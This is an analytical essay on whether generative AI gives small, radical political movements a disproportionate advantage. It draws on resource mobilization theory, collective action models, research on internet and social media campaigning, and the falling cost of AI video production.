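# Will generative AI disproportionately empower small fringe political movements?

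## The question and the two rival predictions

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Parties, campaign groups and extremist organisations adopted it quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and people have argued since about who gains most from it. Many people expect, with either fear or hope, that small fringe groups will gain most, because the software partly replaces the money and staff they lack.

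Political groups can use language models to draft speeches, leaflets, press releases and replies to voters, and to translate them. Image and video generators turn a written description into a poster or a short clip. Voice tools read a script aloud and can imitate a particular person. Chatbots answer voters' questions at any hour. Agents, the newest of these tools, carry out a series of office tasks without step-by-step instructions, such as sorting a membership list, drafting the accounts, or building and updating a website.

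The saving is clearest with images. In *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*, a study of German parties' social media posts, Kruschinski and Votta (2026) point out that a campaign image used to require a photographer, a designer, a location and editing time. An AI image generator makes one in minutes or seconds, and each additional image costs almost nothing. A campaign can also make versions of the same image for different kinds of voter.

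But the large parties can buy the same subscriptions. AI obviously helps small radical groups to some extent, so the question is whether it helps them more than it helps everyone else.

### Small, radical, excluded

The word "fringe" covers three separate properties. A group can be small, with few members, little money and few or no seats. It can be radical, with views outside the range of established parties, meaning parties with secure representation, paid staff and a steady income. And other parties can exclude it by refusing to govern or even vote with it.

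Small size, radicalism and political exclusion often go together, but not always. The Alternative for Germany (AfD), which used AI images far more than its large rivals did in 2025, is radical and excluded, yet it won about a fifth of the vote that year. The Sweden Democrats, also on the radical right, gave Sweden's centre-right government its majority after the 2022 election, so they were radical but not excluded. Team Mirai, a Japanese party that the engineer Takahiro Anno founded in 2025 to modernise government with software, is small but not radical. Die Heimat, the German neo-Nazi party formerly called the NPD, is small, radical and excluded.

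From here on, "fringe movement" means a movement that is both small and radical. Exclusion is worth tracking separately, because a group that nobody will work with can't use an ally's money, meeting halls or reputation.

Most of the evidence classifies parties by something easier to count, such as seats in parliament. Kruschinski and Votta define a major party as one with at least five members in the federal parliament or a state parliament, the usual minimum for recognition as a parliamentary group, which brings staff and speaking time. This definition yields eight major parties and 29 minor ones. Party membership ranges from 56 to 54,292 in the minor parties and from 2,600 to 495,000 in the major ones, so some minor parties are bigger than some major ones. The minor parties also range from far left to far right, and many are moderate and harmless. Findings about minor parties therefore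 apply to fringe movements only if the radical ones behave like the rest.

### What a movement needs

Until the 1970s, American sociologists mostly explained movements by grievances, arguing that people felt deprived, came to share a belief about the cause, and acted. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, thought the evidence for this was weak. They adopted two earlier sociologists' assumption that there is "always enough discontent in any society" to fill a movement's ranks if the movement is well organised and has the resources of some established elite. This assumption is the core of resource mobilization theory. If grievances are always plentiful, they can't explain why one movement grows and another doesn't, so the explanation has to lie in what is scarce: money, labour, organisation and allies.

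Their example is the campaign for Medicare, the American public health insurance for the elderly. A lobbying group created by the trade-union federation AFL-CIO organised pensioners when the bill was already before Congress. The pensioners had not banded together to demand it themselves.

McCarthy and Zald distinguish a movement's adherents, who believe in its goals, from its constituents, who give it money or time. Most of a movement organisation's work is turning adherents into constituents and keeping them. Mobilization cost is all the money and labour the organisation spends on this. It includes production cost, the cost of making a message, which is the same however many people see it. It also includes distribution cost, the cost of getting the message to each person.

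McCarthy and Zald observed that mass mailing had greatly changed how well American movements could compete with ordinary advertisers for people's attention and money. But because supporters who join by post never meet one another, they expected these supporters' donations to be less stable and the organisation to spend more of its income on advertising to keep them. The same would presumably be true of supporters who join through AI-written appeals.

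Bob Edwards and McCarthy later sorted resources into five types. *Mapping social movements momentum* (López Martínez, Sambo and Medina González, 2024) summarises these types and applies them to the Mexican movement for abortion rights. The right-hand column below is this report's own judgement, based on what the software does.

| Resource | What it covers | What generative AI can supply |
|---|---|---|
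| Moral | Public recognition, popularity, outside support | Almost nothing, and clumsy or deceptive use can destroy it |
| Cultural | Tactics, know-how, shared ways of working | A good deal of general advice, less sense of what suits one town |
| Social-organisational | Infrastructure, networks, allied organisations | Help with lists and reminders, but no friendships or allies |
| Human | Labour and skill | Much of the desk work, none of the door-knocking |
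| Material | Money, offices, equipment | No money, though a group needs less of it |

*Lessons from the Khanom nuclear power plant conflict* uses the same five types to analyze the movement against a planned nuclear plant at Khanom, in southern Thailand. The movement drew on a sense of duty to future generations, local ecological knowledge, community associations and university-educated young people. A chatbot could have supplied some of the graduates' skills, but it could not have replaced the associations.

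The theory has known limits. McCarthy and Zald say that they relied on American cases and mostly on organisations of the left. *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, an annotated graduate reading list from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls some of their hypotheses clearly wrong and others quite useful. The list also includes Marshall Ganz's study of California farm workers between 1959 and 1966, in which the United Farm Workers succeeded and a better-funded rival union failed. Ganz attributes this to leaders who had better information and stronger motivation. Resources therefore matter a lot, but better leadership can outweigh them.

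In another study on that list, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert traced elite donations to the Black movement in the United States and found that the money went mostly to moderates. If patrons generally avoid radicals, a radical group has to do without the backing that McCarthy and Zald thought a movement needed, so cheap software should be worth more to it than to a moderate group of the same size. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect a fringe advantage, but it covers only the things that money would have bought.

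### Why sympathisers stay at home

Even a movement with many adherents has trouble getting them to contribute. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people in a large group will not voluntarily work for a shared goal, even if every one of them would be better off for reaching it, unless someone coerces them or offers them a separate personal incentive. The reason is the free-rider problem. One more volunteer won't save a movement that is going to fail, and if the movement is going to succeed, people who stayed at home will benefit too.

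In symbols, a person takes part when

p × B + S > c

where p is the difference that one person makes to the chance of success, B is the value of success to that person, S is the personal reward for taking part, and c is the cost of taking part. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, used a rule of this form for elections, with the voter's sense of duty in the place of S.

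Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, derived a more general version. Suppose k other people take part. Someone who joins them gets the gain G(k+1), pays the cost C(k+1) and receives any reward R. Someone who stays out gets the gain G(k) anyway and suffers any punishment N. Joining is rational when the first total is larger than the second, averaged over the likely values of k:

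R + N > expected value of [C(k+1) − (G(k+1) − G(k))]

G(k+1) − G(k) is what one more participant adds, and p × B is shorthand for the expected value of that addition. S combines R and N because avoiding a punishment is worth as much to the person deciding as receiving an equal reward.

An example with invented numbers shows where AI makes a difference. A new law would be worth €1,000 to a sympathiser, and her help raises its chances by one in a million, so p × B is a tenth of a cent. An evening of handing out leaflets costs her €20 in time and trouble, so she stays at home unless the company, the pride or the pressure from friends is worth about €20 to her. Designing the leaflet takes three hours, which she values at €45. With an image generator it takes ten minutes, worth perhaps €3, so €5 worth of pride is now enough to get her to do it. Handing out the leaflets still costs her €20.

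AI lowers c for volunteers' desk work but barely changes it for marching, canvassing or voting. Persuasive messages might raise a sympathiser's estimate of B or p, but that depends on whether such messages change minds. And c may not have been much of an obstacle for the people who matter most in a radical group. Oliver notes that c is in effect negative for someone who enjoys taking part. Devoted activists were already making posters, and better tools let them make more, which helps the group but doesn't enlarge it.

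AI could also affect S. Rewards go to everyone who takes part, so their total cost grows with turnout, while punishments go only to those who stay away. Oliver therefore expects rewards to work best for small numbers of participants, except where one reward can serve many people at once, as when famous folksingers performed at antiwar rallies in the 1960s. A chatbot for members or a personal newsletter is close to this exception, because each additional reader costs the group almost nothing. But probably few people would find either rewarding. McCarthy and Zald trace the pleasures of membership to small groups that meet face to face.

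Small movements face the collective action problem too, because Olson's exemption for small groups depends on how many people share the benefit. A handful of firms fixing a price is a small group in this sense. A party with 200 members that wants to change national law is not, because millions of people would share the benefit, so it faces the same difficulty as a large party.

Olson's critics, as Oliver summarises them, showed that he overstated his case. A larger group can make collective action more likely, less likely or neither, depending on how the costs and gains are structured. Lupia and Sin (2003), in *Which Public Goods Are Endangered*, revisited his assumptions about communication, which newer technology had made outdated. They concluded that new communication technologies help some collective efforts and hurt others, so these findings do not support a general rule that easier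 communication favours weak groups.

### Equalization and normalization

Political scientists had much the same argument about the internet. Gibson, Margolis and colleagues (2003), in *Election Campaigning on the WWW in the USA and UK*, report the early suggestion that it might disproportionately benefit fringe and minor parties, since a website cost little and had no editor to keep them out. They also report the counterargument that attracting visitors was expensive, and the major parties had the press coverage and advertising budgets to do it. As sites became more elaborate, they also needed full-time skilled staff.

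The two hypotheses are still called equalization, in which a new communication technology narrows the gap between small and large parties, and normalization, in which large parties carry their existing advantages over to the new technology. In the internet era, the evidence shifted more than once between supporting equalization and supporting normalization.

Kruschinski and Votta use AI images to illustrate both predictions. Equalization could follow because a party without an agency or a designer can now produce professional-looking material. Normalization could follow because a rich party can pay for better tools, specialist staff, training and legal checks, and can fit the software into its existing campaign operation. McCarthy and Zald's work also supports normalization, because they argue that older organisations are more likely to last, given their ties to supporters, fundraising experience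 and known name. However, Kruschinski and Votta expect established parties to hesitate to use AI, because their procedures are centralised and being caught misusing it would damage their reputation. If the gap between large and small parties narrows because the large ones hold back, it could widen again once they use AI more freely.

The two hypotheses can also both be right about different parts of a movement's work. AI might equalize movements' ability to produce material but leave their ability to distribute it as unequal as before.

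### Four tests

"Disproportionately" is best understood as relative to each party's starting point. Suppose a small party has €20,000 and spends half on making material and half on distributing it, while a large party has €20 million and spends a tenth on making material and the rest on distribution. If AI cut production costs to zero and both parties put the savings into advertising, the small party's advertising would double to €20,000, while the large party's would grow by a ninth, from €18 million to €20 million. The small party would gain far more by this measure, but the gap in euros would widen by almost €2 million, and the large party would still spend 1,000 times as much on advertising, down from 1,800 times.

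Four things can then be measured, and a group may do well on one and badly on the next.

Adoption, or whether small groups use AI more than large ones, is the easiest to measure because researchers can count posts. But high use is weak evidence of advantage. It may only mean that a group has no photographer, and a party that publishes very little can reach a high percentage with a few AI images.

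Cost is harder to measure, because nobody publishes the accounts of a group with forty members. The test is whether a small group's mobilization cost falls by a larger share than a big party's. If volunteers already made all of a group's material for free, generative AI saves labour but no money. A group that never made videos saves nothing, but it can start making them.

Reach is the number of people who see a message, and the test is whether a small group's reach grows by a larger factor than a large group's. Platforms disclose reach only patchily, so studies tend to measure engagement instead, meaning likes, comments, shares and other reactions. Kruschinski and Votta follow standard practice and add these together, which counts a thousand angry comments the same as a thousand approving ones.

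The other three are supposed to lead to support, in votes or members. Gibson and McAllister, in *Normalising or Equalising Party Competition*, insist that both hypotheses depend on this link. Large parties' dominance of a technology doesn't reinforce their position if it wins them no votes, and it is hard to see any shift of power if small parties match them online but gain no support. Electoral rules complicate the measurement. A German party that doubles its vote from 1 to 2 per cent normally still wins no seats, because of the 5 per cent threshold. Some extremist groups don't want votes, and they may consider twenty new recruits in a year a great success.

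## What happened when the internet made campaigning cheaper

The internet is the closest precedent for generative AI, because it also removed one large expense from campaigning and left others in place. Before the web, a party that wanted ten thousand people to read its programme had to print and post ten thousand copies, or hope that a newspaper would summarise it. With a website, each additional reader cost almost nothing. The internet mostly lowered the cost of distribution, whereas generative AI mostly lowers the cost of production. But people had much the same hopes for small parties then, and researchers have had thirty years to check them.

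### Party websites

In late 1996, a few months before a British general election, Rachel Gibson and Stephen Ward sent questionnaires to party officials and inspected the parties' websites for graphics, links and professional design. The minor parties' sites compared well with those of the major parties. Gibson and McAllister quote Gibson and Ward's conclusion that the internet was doing more "to equalize exposure of parties' ideas" than other media.

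American evidence pointed the other way. Margolis and Resnick (1999) report in *Party Competition on the Internet in the United States and Britain* that minor parties in the United States had a head start online but had lost it by 1996. They called this normalization and looked for it in both countries by counting what a voter might come across, such as directory listings, links from other sites and news mentions. The Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats had 75 of the 119 British party sites in Yahoo's directory. In the United States, the Democratic and Republican national sites each had more than 3,000 incoming links. The Libertarian Party's site had nearly 80 per cent as many, but the party had less money to pay search engines for prominent placement and received less attention on general political sites.

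Margolis and Resnick thought their American evidence leaned towards normalization but was "hardly conclusive". Their hypothesis also allowed minor parties to do better on the web than in newspapers, as long as the major parties stayed far ahead. A believer in equalization could have claimed the same result as support, and this ambiguity caused problems for the next twenty years.

By the mid-2000s, most researchers had accepted normalization, the view that large parties would keep their advantage online. As more voters went online, the large parties paid for better sites, with more information and more ways to donate or take part. The few studies of voters also supported normalization. Ward's 2011 analysis of British Columbia, which Gibson and McAllister summarise, is the closest to a direct test for fringe parties. It found that these parties were about as successful after the internet arrived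 as before, and that their success seemed to have little to do with whether they had a website. Other studies found that few people visited party sites, and that those who did were already more partisan and more interested in politics than most.

### Social media and the return of the outsiders

Facebook, Twitter and YouTube gave small parties a second chance, because pages were free and came with a ready-made design. Gibson and McAllister tracked the change in Australia using a survey that asks all candidates in national elections how they campaigned. They compared the Greens, then the largest minor party, with the two major groups, Labor and the Liberal–National coalition. The table gives the percentage of candidates who used each tool.

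| Tool and election | Liberal–National | Labor | Greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own website, 2001 | 56 | 41 | 26 |
| Own website, 2004 | 53 | 42 | 55 |
| Own website, 2007 | 64 | 49 | 27 |
| Own website, 2010 | 83 | 69 | 31 |
| Social networking pages, 2007 | 35 | 30 | 37 |
| Social networking pages, 2010 | 48 | 49 | 62 |

The Greens fell far behind on websites, although they consistently rated the internet as more important than their rivals did. On social media they caught up, and their apparent lead there is small enough to be due to chance. Gibson and McAllister also suggest that small parties moved to free platforms because good websites had become too expensive for them.

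Gibson and McAllister then tested whether online campaigning won votes in 2007 and 2010, controlling for incumbency, hours of campaigning, the number of party workers and many other factors. Labor candidates with their own website won about 2.4 percentage points more than similar candidates without one, though this result meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. Greens with a website did no better than those without. Greens who used social media more did better, but only by about 0.4 of a point for each standard deviation of extra use. Labor candidates who used it more did no better, and Liberal–National candidates who used it more did worse. These correlations may not reflect the effects of online campaigning. Gibson and McAllister suspect that the coalition's least promising candidates turned to social media as a last resort. Similarly, a lively Green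 branch might have been good at both using Facebook and winning votes.

In a later book, *When the Nerds Go Marching In* (2020), Gibson described the history of internet campaigning as a cycle. Vanden Eynde, Put and Maddens (2022) explain how it works in *The coming of age for paid digital campaigning*. Outsiders try a new tool first because it is cheap and they have little to lose. As campaigns learn to use it better, they need specialists, the cost rises and richer competitors take over. The cycle starts again when another tool arrives. Websites went through it first, followed by social media.

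Hungary fits this model well. According to *History of Online Campaigning in Hungary*, the opposition used Facebook between 2014 and 2019 to make up for its disadvantages elsewhere, while the governing parties relied more on traditional media. Bene, Petrekanics and Bene, in *Ki mit költ?*, found that the opposition spent more than the government side on Facebook advertising in both 2019 campaigns, for the European Parliament and local councils. The government side then made social media a priority. *Pro-government political advertisements are in record heights in Hungary* (2024), by the Budapest research institute Political Capital, puts pro-government spending on Facebook and Google at about €1 million in just over three months, five times as much as all the opposition parties together. In 2025 an analyst at the institute told the broadcaster DW that 87 per cent of that year's political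 advertising money was linked to the government. But advertising money did not decide everything, since the new opposition party Tisza won about 30 per cent of the Hungarian vote in the European election of June 2024.

Belgium shows the early part of the cycle, because paid online advertising in election campaigns became legal there only in 2019. Candidates must declare what they spend on each kind of campaigning, and Vanden Eynde and colleagues used these declarations for 1,798 candidates in that year's federal election. Among candidates who spent anything, 89 per cent of incumbents and 76 per cent of challengers paid for digital tools. But among candidates with similar total spending and similar legal spending limits, an incumbent's odds of paying for digital tools were less than half a challenger's. Among candidates who paid for digital tools, incumbents spent 13 per cent of their budgets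 on them and challengers 16 per cent.

Vanden Eynde and colleagues call this strong support for equalization, but the gap between incumbents and challengers, though narrower online, was still very wide. The average incumbent spent €25,618 on the whole campaign and the average challenger €3,789. If the percentages above applied to these averages, an incumbent would have spent about €3,300 on digital campaigning and a challenger about €600. That is a ratio of between five and six to one, compared with nearly seven to one for all campaign spending. The data leave out the free use of social media and any party that had not won a federal seat in 2014. Many of the "challengers" were ordinary candidates of large parties.

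Fischer and Gilardi (2023), in *Level Playing Field or Politics as Usual?*, studied the 91 national votes on policy proposals that Switzerland held between 2010 and 2020. In each vote, one camp backed the government's position and the other, the challengers, opposed it. The study covered relevant posts from 473 Facebook pages of parties, associations and unions in the four weeks before each vote. The government camp posted more in 58 of the 91 campaigns, but it also had more organisations, 46 on average against 27. Per organisation, the challengers posted 32 per cent more, and each of their posts drew 35 per cent more engagement and 90 per cent more shares.

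Fischer and Gilardi also compared Facebook with newspaper advertising, where a quarter page in the tabloid *Blick* costs 11,300 francs. Facebook campaigns were more evenly balanced on average than newspaper campaigns, especially after 2014. As they acknowledge, they were comparing free posts with expensive advertisements, so some narrowing was almost inevitable. The challengers were often not small, because the Swiss People's Party and the Social Democrats, both parties of government, count as challengers when they oppose a government position.

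### Why the researchers disagree

Machado (2024), in *Can't buy me love?*, says that most researchers have found normalization, and cites nine publications for it and four for equalization. But the publications don't all measure the same thing, and some of the disagreement disappears when they are grouped by what they measure.

Márton Bene, one of the researchers behind the Hungarian advertising study, made this case using the Facebook activity of 186 parties in 28 countries during the 2019 European election. In the abstract, reprinted in ELTE's *New publication* (2021), he distinguishes who is ahead online (the absolute question) from how large the gap is (the relative question). In absolute terms, he found equalization in posting and advertising but normalization in followers and engagement, where the large parties led. In relative terms, social media reduced inequality on all of these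 measures.

Small parties usually look much stronger on supply, meaning their posting and advertising, than on demand, meaning the followers and engagement they get from the public. According to Kruschinski and Votta, AI images won large and small German parties about the same extra engagement in 2025, so cheaper supply did not overcome small parties' weakness on demand there.

Electoral rules also matter. Vanden Eynde and colleagues point out that most of the research covers English-speaking countries with majoritarian elections and loose limits on campaign money. Under proportional representation, a small party has a better chance of winning seats and so more reason to campaign online. Spending limits also push candidates towards whatever reaches the most voters per euro. Anstead and Chadwick, in *Parties Election Campaigning and Internet*, argue that party organisation and the electoral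 environment can speed up or slow down internet campaigning, because they determine how useful it is to candidates. This may partly explain why Margolis and Resnick found minor parties more prominent online in Britain than in the United States, although Britain does not elect its parliament proportionally. The most prominent minor-party sites in Britain belonged to regional nationalists, whose voters are concentrated enough to win seats.

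### What Twitter did for newcomers' donations

None of the party studies provides strong evidence about what a new tool caused. *Social Media and Political Contributions* (Petrova, Sen and Yildirim, 2020) provides stronger evidence. It tracks donations of less than $1,000 to 1,834 candidates for the US Congress who had opened Twitter accounts by 2014.

A simple comparison of donations before and after joining won't do, because a candidate might join in the same week that the campaign hires a fundraiser. Petrova and colleagues therefore used the fact that Twitter was much more popular in some states than in others. A new fundraiser should help a candidate in any state, but Twitter should help more where more people use it. In simplified form, they estimated

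log(weekly donations) = β₁ × T + β₂ × T × P + M + controls

T is 0 before the candidate joins Twitter and 1 afterwards. P is Twitter's share of all web page views in the state that year. M stands for everything particular to that candidate in that month, so the estimate comes from comparing weeks within the same month of the same campaign. The main coefficient, β₂, measures how much more a candidate gains from joining where Twitter is more popular.

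The method fails if something else that raises donations happens in the same week a politician joins Twitter and is stronger in states where more people use Twitter. Petrova and colleagues could not rule this out directly, but they checked the most likely causes and found no such jump in twelve categories of campaign spending, television advertising and news coverage.

In 2014, during the month a politician joined Twitter, the weekly effect was 22.8 per cent larger in a state with high Twitter use (the 75th percentile) than in one with low use (the 25th). The difference was 41.4 per cent for newcomers, meaning politicians who had never won a seat in Congress, and indistinguishable from zero for experienced politicians.

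The amounts were small, however. Candidates received an average of $1,534 a week in these smaller donations around the time they joined, so 22.8 per cent is about $350 a week. If the effect disappeared after eight weeks, the total gain was $2,565, or 0.7 per cent of the average House candidate's total fundraising. If it lasted until the election, the gain was $7,728, or 2 per cent. For newcomers, the range was 1 to 3.1 per cent. These figures compare states with high and low Twitter use, so the full effect of having an account may be somewhat larger. In 2009, when fewer people used Twitter, the gain was between $294 and $857.

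Newcomers gained donations and established politicians did not, which narrowed the gap between them, but the gain was far too small to overcome a serious shortage of money. The extra money came from people who had not given to the candidate before, and the gain was concentrated among candidates who were not already on Facebook. Petrova and colleagues conclude that Twitter mainly informed people that the candidate existed. An obscure fringe group could benefit in the same way, but one that is already notorious probably has less to gain. Most of the newcomers were presumably Democrats or Republicans, so the study provides much less evidence about radical politicians than about new ones.

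### Who gained votes from mobile internet

The best evidence on votes concerns 3G mobile networks, which first made it practical to browse the web and watch video on a phone. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined maps of 3G coverage with regional results from 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies between 2007 and 2018. Coverage reached some regions earlier than others, so they could compare how each region's vote changed as its coverage grew, controlling for fixed differences between regions and for changes that affected every region in a given year.

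In an average region, the share of people with 3G access rose from 37 to 90 per cent over the decade. Guriev and colleagues estimate that this expansion reduced the incumbent party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populist parties gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6. The estimates are separate, so they don't add up to zero. Non-populist opposition parties and the Greens gained nothing. Turnout fell by about 2 points, which accounts for only part of the changes in vote share. Guriev and colleagues also checked their method using the frequency of lightning strikes, which damage equipment and slow the building of mobile networks, and got consistent results.

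These effects are large, much larger than any in the party studies, and party size can't easily explain them. If 3G had helped parties only because they lacked money or television coverage, small moderate parties should have gained too. Guriev (2020), in *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet*, suggests that social media let populists bypass elite-controlled media, and that populist messages suit short posts because they are simpler. The Greens, by this account, have a more complicated message that asks voters to take responsibility for the planet. Guriev and colleagues did not test these explanations, so it is still unclear why populists gained and others did not.

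The Australian Greens' small gain from social media doesn't fit this pattern, but that finding is based on candidates' own use of the tools in two elections, and Gibson and McAllister suspect that it reflects the number of young voters on those platforms. The European estimate is a better guide to what happens when nearly everyone gets the technology. But that estimate doesn't settle whether fringe movements benefit, because populist parties can be large. A populist party with a third of the vote benefits from its message as much as a tiny one does, and perhaps more, since people already know its name.

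Message also mattered on a single platform, Facebook, in Germany's 2017 election. *Systematically Monitoring Social Media* (2018) compares the Facebook activity of seven parties and their candidates. The AfD's candidates and branches published only an average number of posts but received far more engagement than any other party's, with the largest lead in shares. The AfD's advantage came from how people reacted to its posts, so producing more of them was not its main need.

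New parties are not always poor. Machado analysed all 1,383 Facebook posts by the nine parties with parliamentary seats in the four weeks before Portugal's election of January 2022. Parties younger than Facebook had larger audiences and more engagement than older ones, although they posted less often (136 posts per party against 168). Among the same nine parties, those that spent more on the campaign also did better. The two results are compatible because two of the four new parties, the far-right Chega and the free-market Liberal Initiative, were among the five biggest spenders. Chega spent about €615,000, less than a fifth of what the Socialists spent but ten times as much as Livre, a small new party of the left. This makes it difficult to separate the effects of Chega's radicalism, novelty and money.

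### Movements without a party

For movements outside parliament, the internet made some kinds of participation nearly effortless. Jennifer Earl and Katrina Kimport, in *Digitally Enabled Social Change* (2011), studied online petitions, boycotts, and letter-writing and email campaigns. Signing a petition at home takes a minute, so even a faint sense of duty can be enough to prompt it. Earl and Kimport also found that one person or a handful could run such a campaign without a formal organisation. This is probably the most encouraging result in the literature for very small groups, but it applies only to actions that people can complete on a screen.

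Online activity is not equally cheap for everyone, either. Schradie, a sociologist, compared 34 groups in North Carolina that were fighting over collective bargaining for public employees. Unions and civil rights groups were on one side, and Tea Party groups and conservative think tanks were on the other. Schradie scored each group on its website, Facebook and Twitter use, including how much people responded. Groups with middle- and upper-class members scored much higher. Only one of more than 60,000 tweets came from a working-class group.

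Some of the reasons were material. Activists in the working-class groups lacked reliable computers or phones, worked two or three jobs, or had to hand in their phones at the start of a shift. Others had the skills but told Schradie that they were not "a computer person". Some were afraid. Black university cleaners had found nooses at work after they began to organise a union, and they felt that posting in their own names was more dangerous than acting through a church or community group.

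Schradie's book on the same research, *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2019), adds organisation and ideology to class as influences on online activity. Groups with a hierarchy and a division of labour did more online than loosely organised ones, because somebody had the job of posting every day, and conservative groups did more than progressive ones. The sample is small and comes from one conflict in one state, where class and race overlapped heavily, but the findings are a good reason not to treat outsiders as one category. A fringe group of comfortable retirees could gain a lot from free platforms, while one of shift workers might gain very little. In radical groups of any class, members may also fear losing their jobs if their employers identify them. Anonymity reduces this risk, and Gibson and McAllister list it among the reasons why the far right took to the web.

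Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who did fieldwork at the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul, argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that movements that grow quickly online often become enormous before they have learned to make decisions together. Protesters using social media filled the park within days, but when the government offered talks, they had no representatives whom everyone accepted and no established way of changing tactics. Tufekci contrasts this with the 1963 March on Washington, whose organisers had to arrange transport, food and sound equipment and settle disputes among the sponsoring groups. That tedious work built trust and experience that the civil rights movement could use afterwards, and the internet let later movements skip it.

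Tufekci's evidence is a set of cases, so it can't show how often easy growth leads to failure, and many movements that organised slowly also failed. Most of the cases are mass protests. A fringe group with forty members has no crowd to manage, but it does need tasks that turn curious newcomers into committed members, and making leaflets or running the website has often served that purpose.

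## What generative AI does to the cost of making and translating material

Because generative AI mainly cuts production costs, it should in theory help small groups more than large ones. A group with few viewers spreads the cost of a video over fewer people, so it pays more per viewer.

### The cost of a view

Suppose a message costs F to produce and N people see it. Getting it to each viewer costs d, for example the price a platform charges to show it as an advertisement. The cost per view is then

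F/N + d

In a hypothetical example, a conventional video costs $10,000 to make (F) and two cents per view to distribute. A group that reaches 20,000 people pays 52 cents per view, 50 of them for production. A party that reaches 5 million people pays 2.2 cents, so the group pays about 24 times as much per view. If AI cuts F to $100, the group pays 2.5 cents per view and the party 2.0 cents, so the group pays 1.25 times as much.

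The group now pays nearly the same price as the party but still has far less money to spend. A campaign that has a budget of B and makes one video can buy (B − F)/d views. The table compares a group with $20,000 to a party with $2 million.

| Production cost and price per view | Group's views | Party's views | Party's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 and 2 cents | 500,000 | 99.5 million | 199 to 1 |
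| $100 and 2 cents | 995,000 | almost 100 million | about 100 to 1 |
| $100 and 4 cents | 497,500 | almost 50 million | about 100 to 1 |

Cheap production nearly doubles the group's views and adds half a per cent to the party's. But even if production were free, the party would still get about 100 times as many views, because its budget is 100 times as large. Each side saves $9,900 and spends it on 495,000 extra views, so the party stays 99 million views ahead.

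Large parties usually make more than one video, however, so they save more in total. The gap in views would then grow even as the ratio shrank, as the gap in advertising money did in the earlier example of two parties' budgets.

The last row of the table shows what happens if distribution becomes twice as expensive. This could happen if everyone publishes more, because platforms auction advertising space and people don't have more hours to watch. The group ends up with slightly fewer views than it had before AI, and the party loses half of its views. Doubling the price doesn't change the ratio between their views, because both pay the same price. Posts that nobody pays to promote would instead face more competition for the same space in people's feeds.

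The groups that gain most in this model are those that previously couldn't afford a video. A group with $5,000 gets no views when a video costs $10,000 and 245,000 views when it costs $100.

### What an AI video costs

Real production budgets can be much larger than $10,000. Julie Sweet, of the American political consultants' trade association, told the news site NOTUS about a small campaign that needs many digital advertisements but doesn't have a $200,000 production budget. The fall in the price of AI video makes a big difference to a campaign like that.

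In early 2025 Google charged 50 cents per second for video from its Veo 2 model, according to eWeek's *Google Veo 2’s Steep Price*. Later that year it cut the price of the newer Veo 3 from 75 cents per second to 40, and the price of a faster version from 40 cents to 15, according to AiNews' *Google Cuts Veo 3 Video AI Pricing, Adds Vertical and 1080p Support*. By November 2026 Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash cost 7 cents per second, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026). The Chinese model Vidu Q4 Preview started at 0.09 yuan per second, a little over one US cent, according to TMTPost's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*. At these prices, 30 seconds of video costs about $2 with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and about 40 cents with Vidu Q4 Preview.

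List prices leave out failed attempts, so the real price is the list price multiplied by the number of attempts, according to *Sora 2 Costs Ten Cents a Second* (2026), an article about OpenAI's video model. In June 2025 Kalshi, a prediction market that resembles a betting site, showed a 30-second AI advertisement during the NBA Finals. Its maker, P.J. Accetturo, needed 300 to 400 attempts to get 15 usable clips. A Kalshi spokesman told NPR that the AI prompting had cost less than $2,000 (*An AI video ad is making a splash*, 2025). The spokesman would not disclose Accetturo's fee, and Kalshi also had to pay for the airtime.

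At the November 2026 price of 7 cents per second, 350 attempts would cost at most about $370, since the model limits each one to 15 seconds. Accetturo's two days of work would cost another $480 at $30 an hour. If production cost $850 instead of $100, the small group in the first example above would pay about three times as much per view as the party, instead of 1.25 times. An unpaid volunteer would lower the cost, but only if the group has one who can do the work. Accetturo, an advertising veteran, warned that a low cost does not mean anyone can make such an advertisement.

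The skill may matter less as AI agents do more of the work. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) describes a promotional video for a start-up that cost about $2. The user described the video, and the general-purpose model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code for it, found material and added the voice and animation. Changing such a video means editing a few lines of code instead of generating the clip again and hoping for a better one. The creator Nate Herk gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a single open-ended instruction and got back a finished YouTube video, including research, script and narration in a cloned voice. People chose to publicise these successes, so they show what is possible rather than what a typical user gets.

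Professional firms that work for established politicians save money too. The Republican firm FP1 Strategies made a 30-second spot in a day, without actors or a set, for a political action committee supporting a candidate for governor of South Carolina. Trent Wisecup, a partner at the firm, told Campaigns & Elections (*‘A Parody Tool’*) that the client paid only the production fee. He expects the people who know how to use the tools to pull ahead of everyone else. This is the normalization argument, and he would profit if it proved right. In Louisiana, the consultant Lionel Rainey helped make an advertisement produced entirely with AI except for a real picture of the candidate and his family. It cost far less than a conventional one, according to Talk 107.3's *AI Political Ads Hit Louisiana Campaign Trail as 2026 Races Heat Up* (2026), but a small team still spent several days on it.

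The Louisiana and Kalshi advertisements both drew extra attention because they were made with AI, which amounts to free distribution. This extra attention will presumably shrink as AI advertisements become common, so early users benefit more.

American campaigns spend most of their money on getting their messages seen. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 such ads by October 2026, or roughly $620,000 per ad. AI video costs so little to make that most of this money must have paid for airtime and placement, which a fringe group can't afford.

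Some people expect AI to cut distribution costs as well. An interviewee in Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026) argues that a campaign can have AI make a commercial, place it on social media, watch the response and adjust the placements, all for a tiny fraction of the usual cost. This would save a media consultant's fee, and better targeting could make a small budget go further, but the platform still charges for every advertisement it shows.

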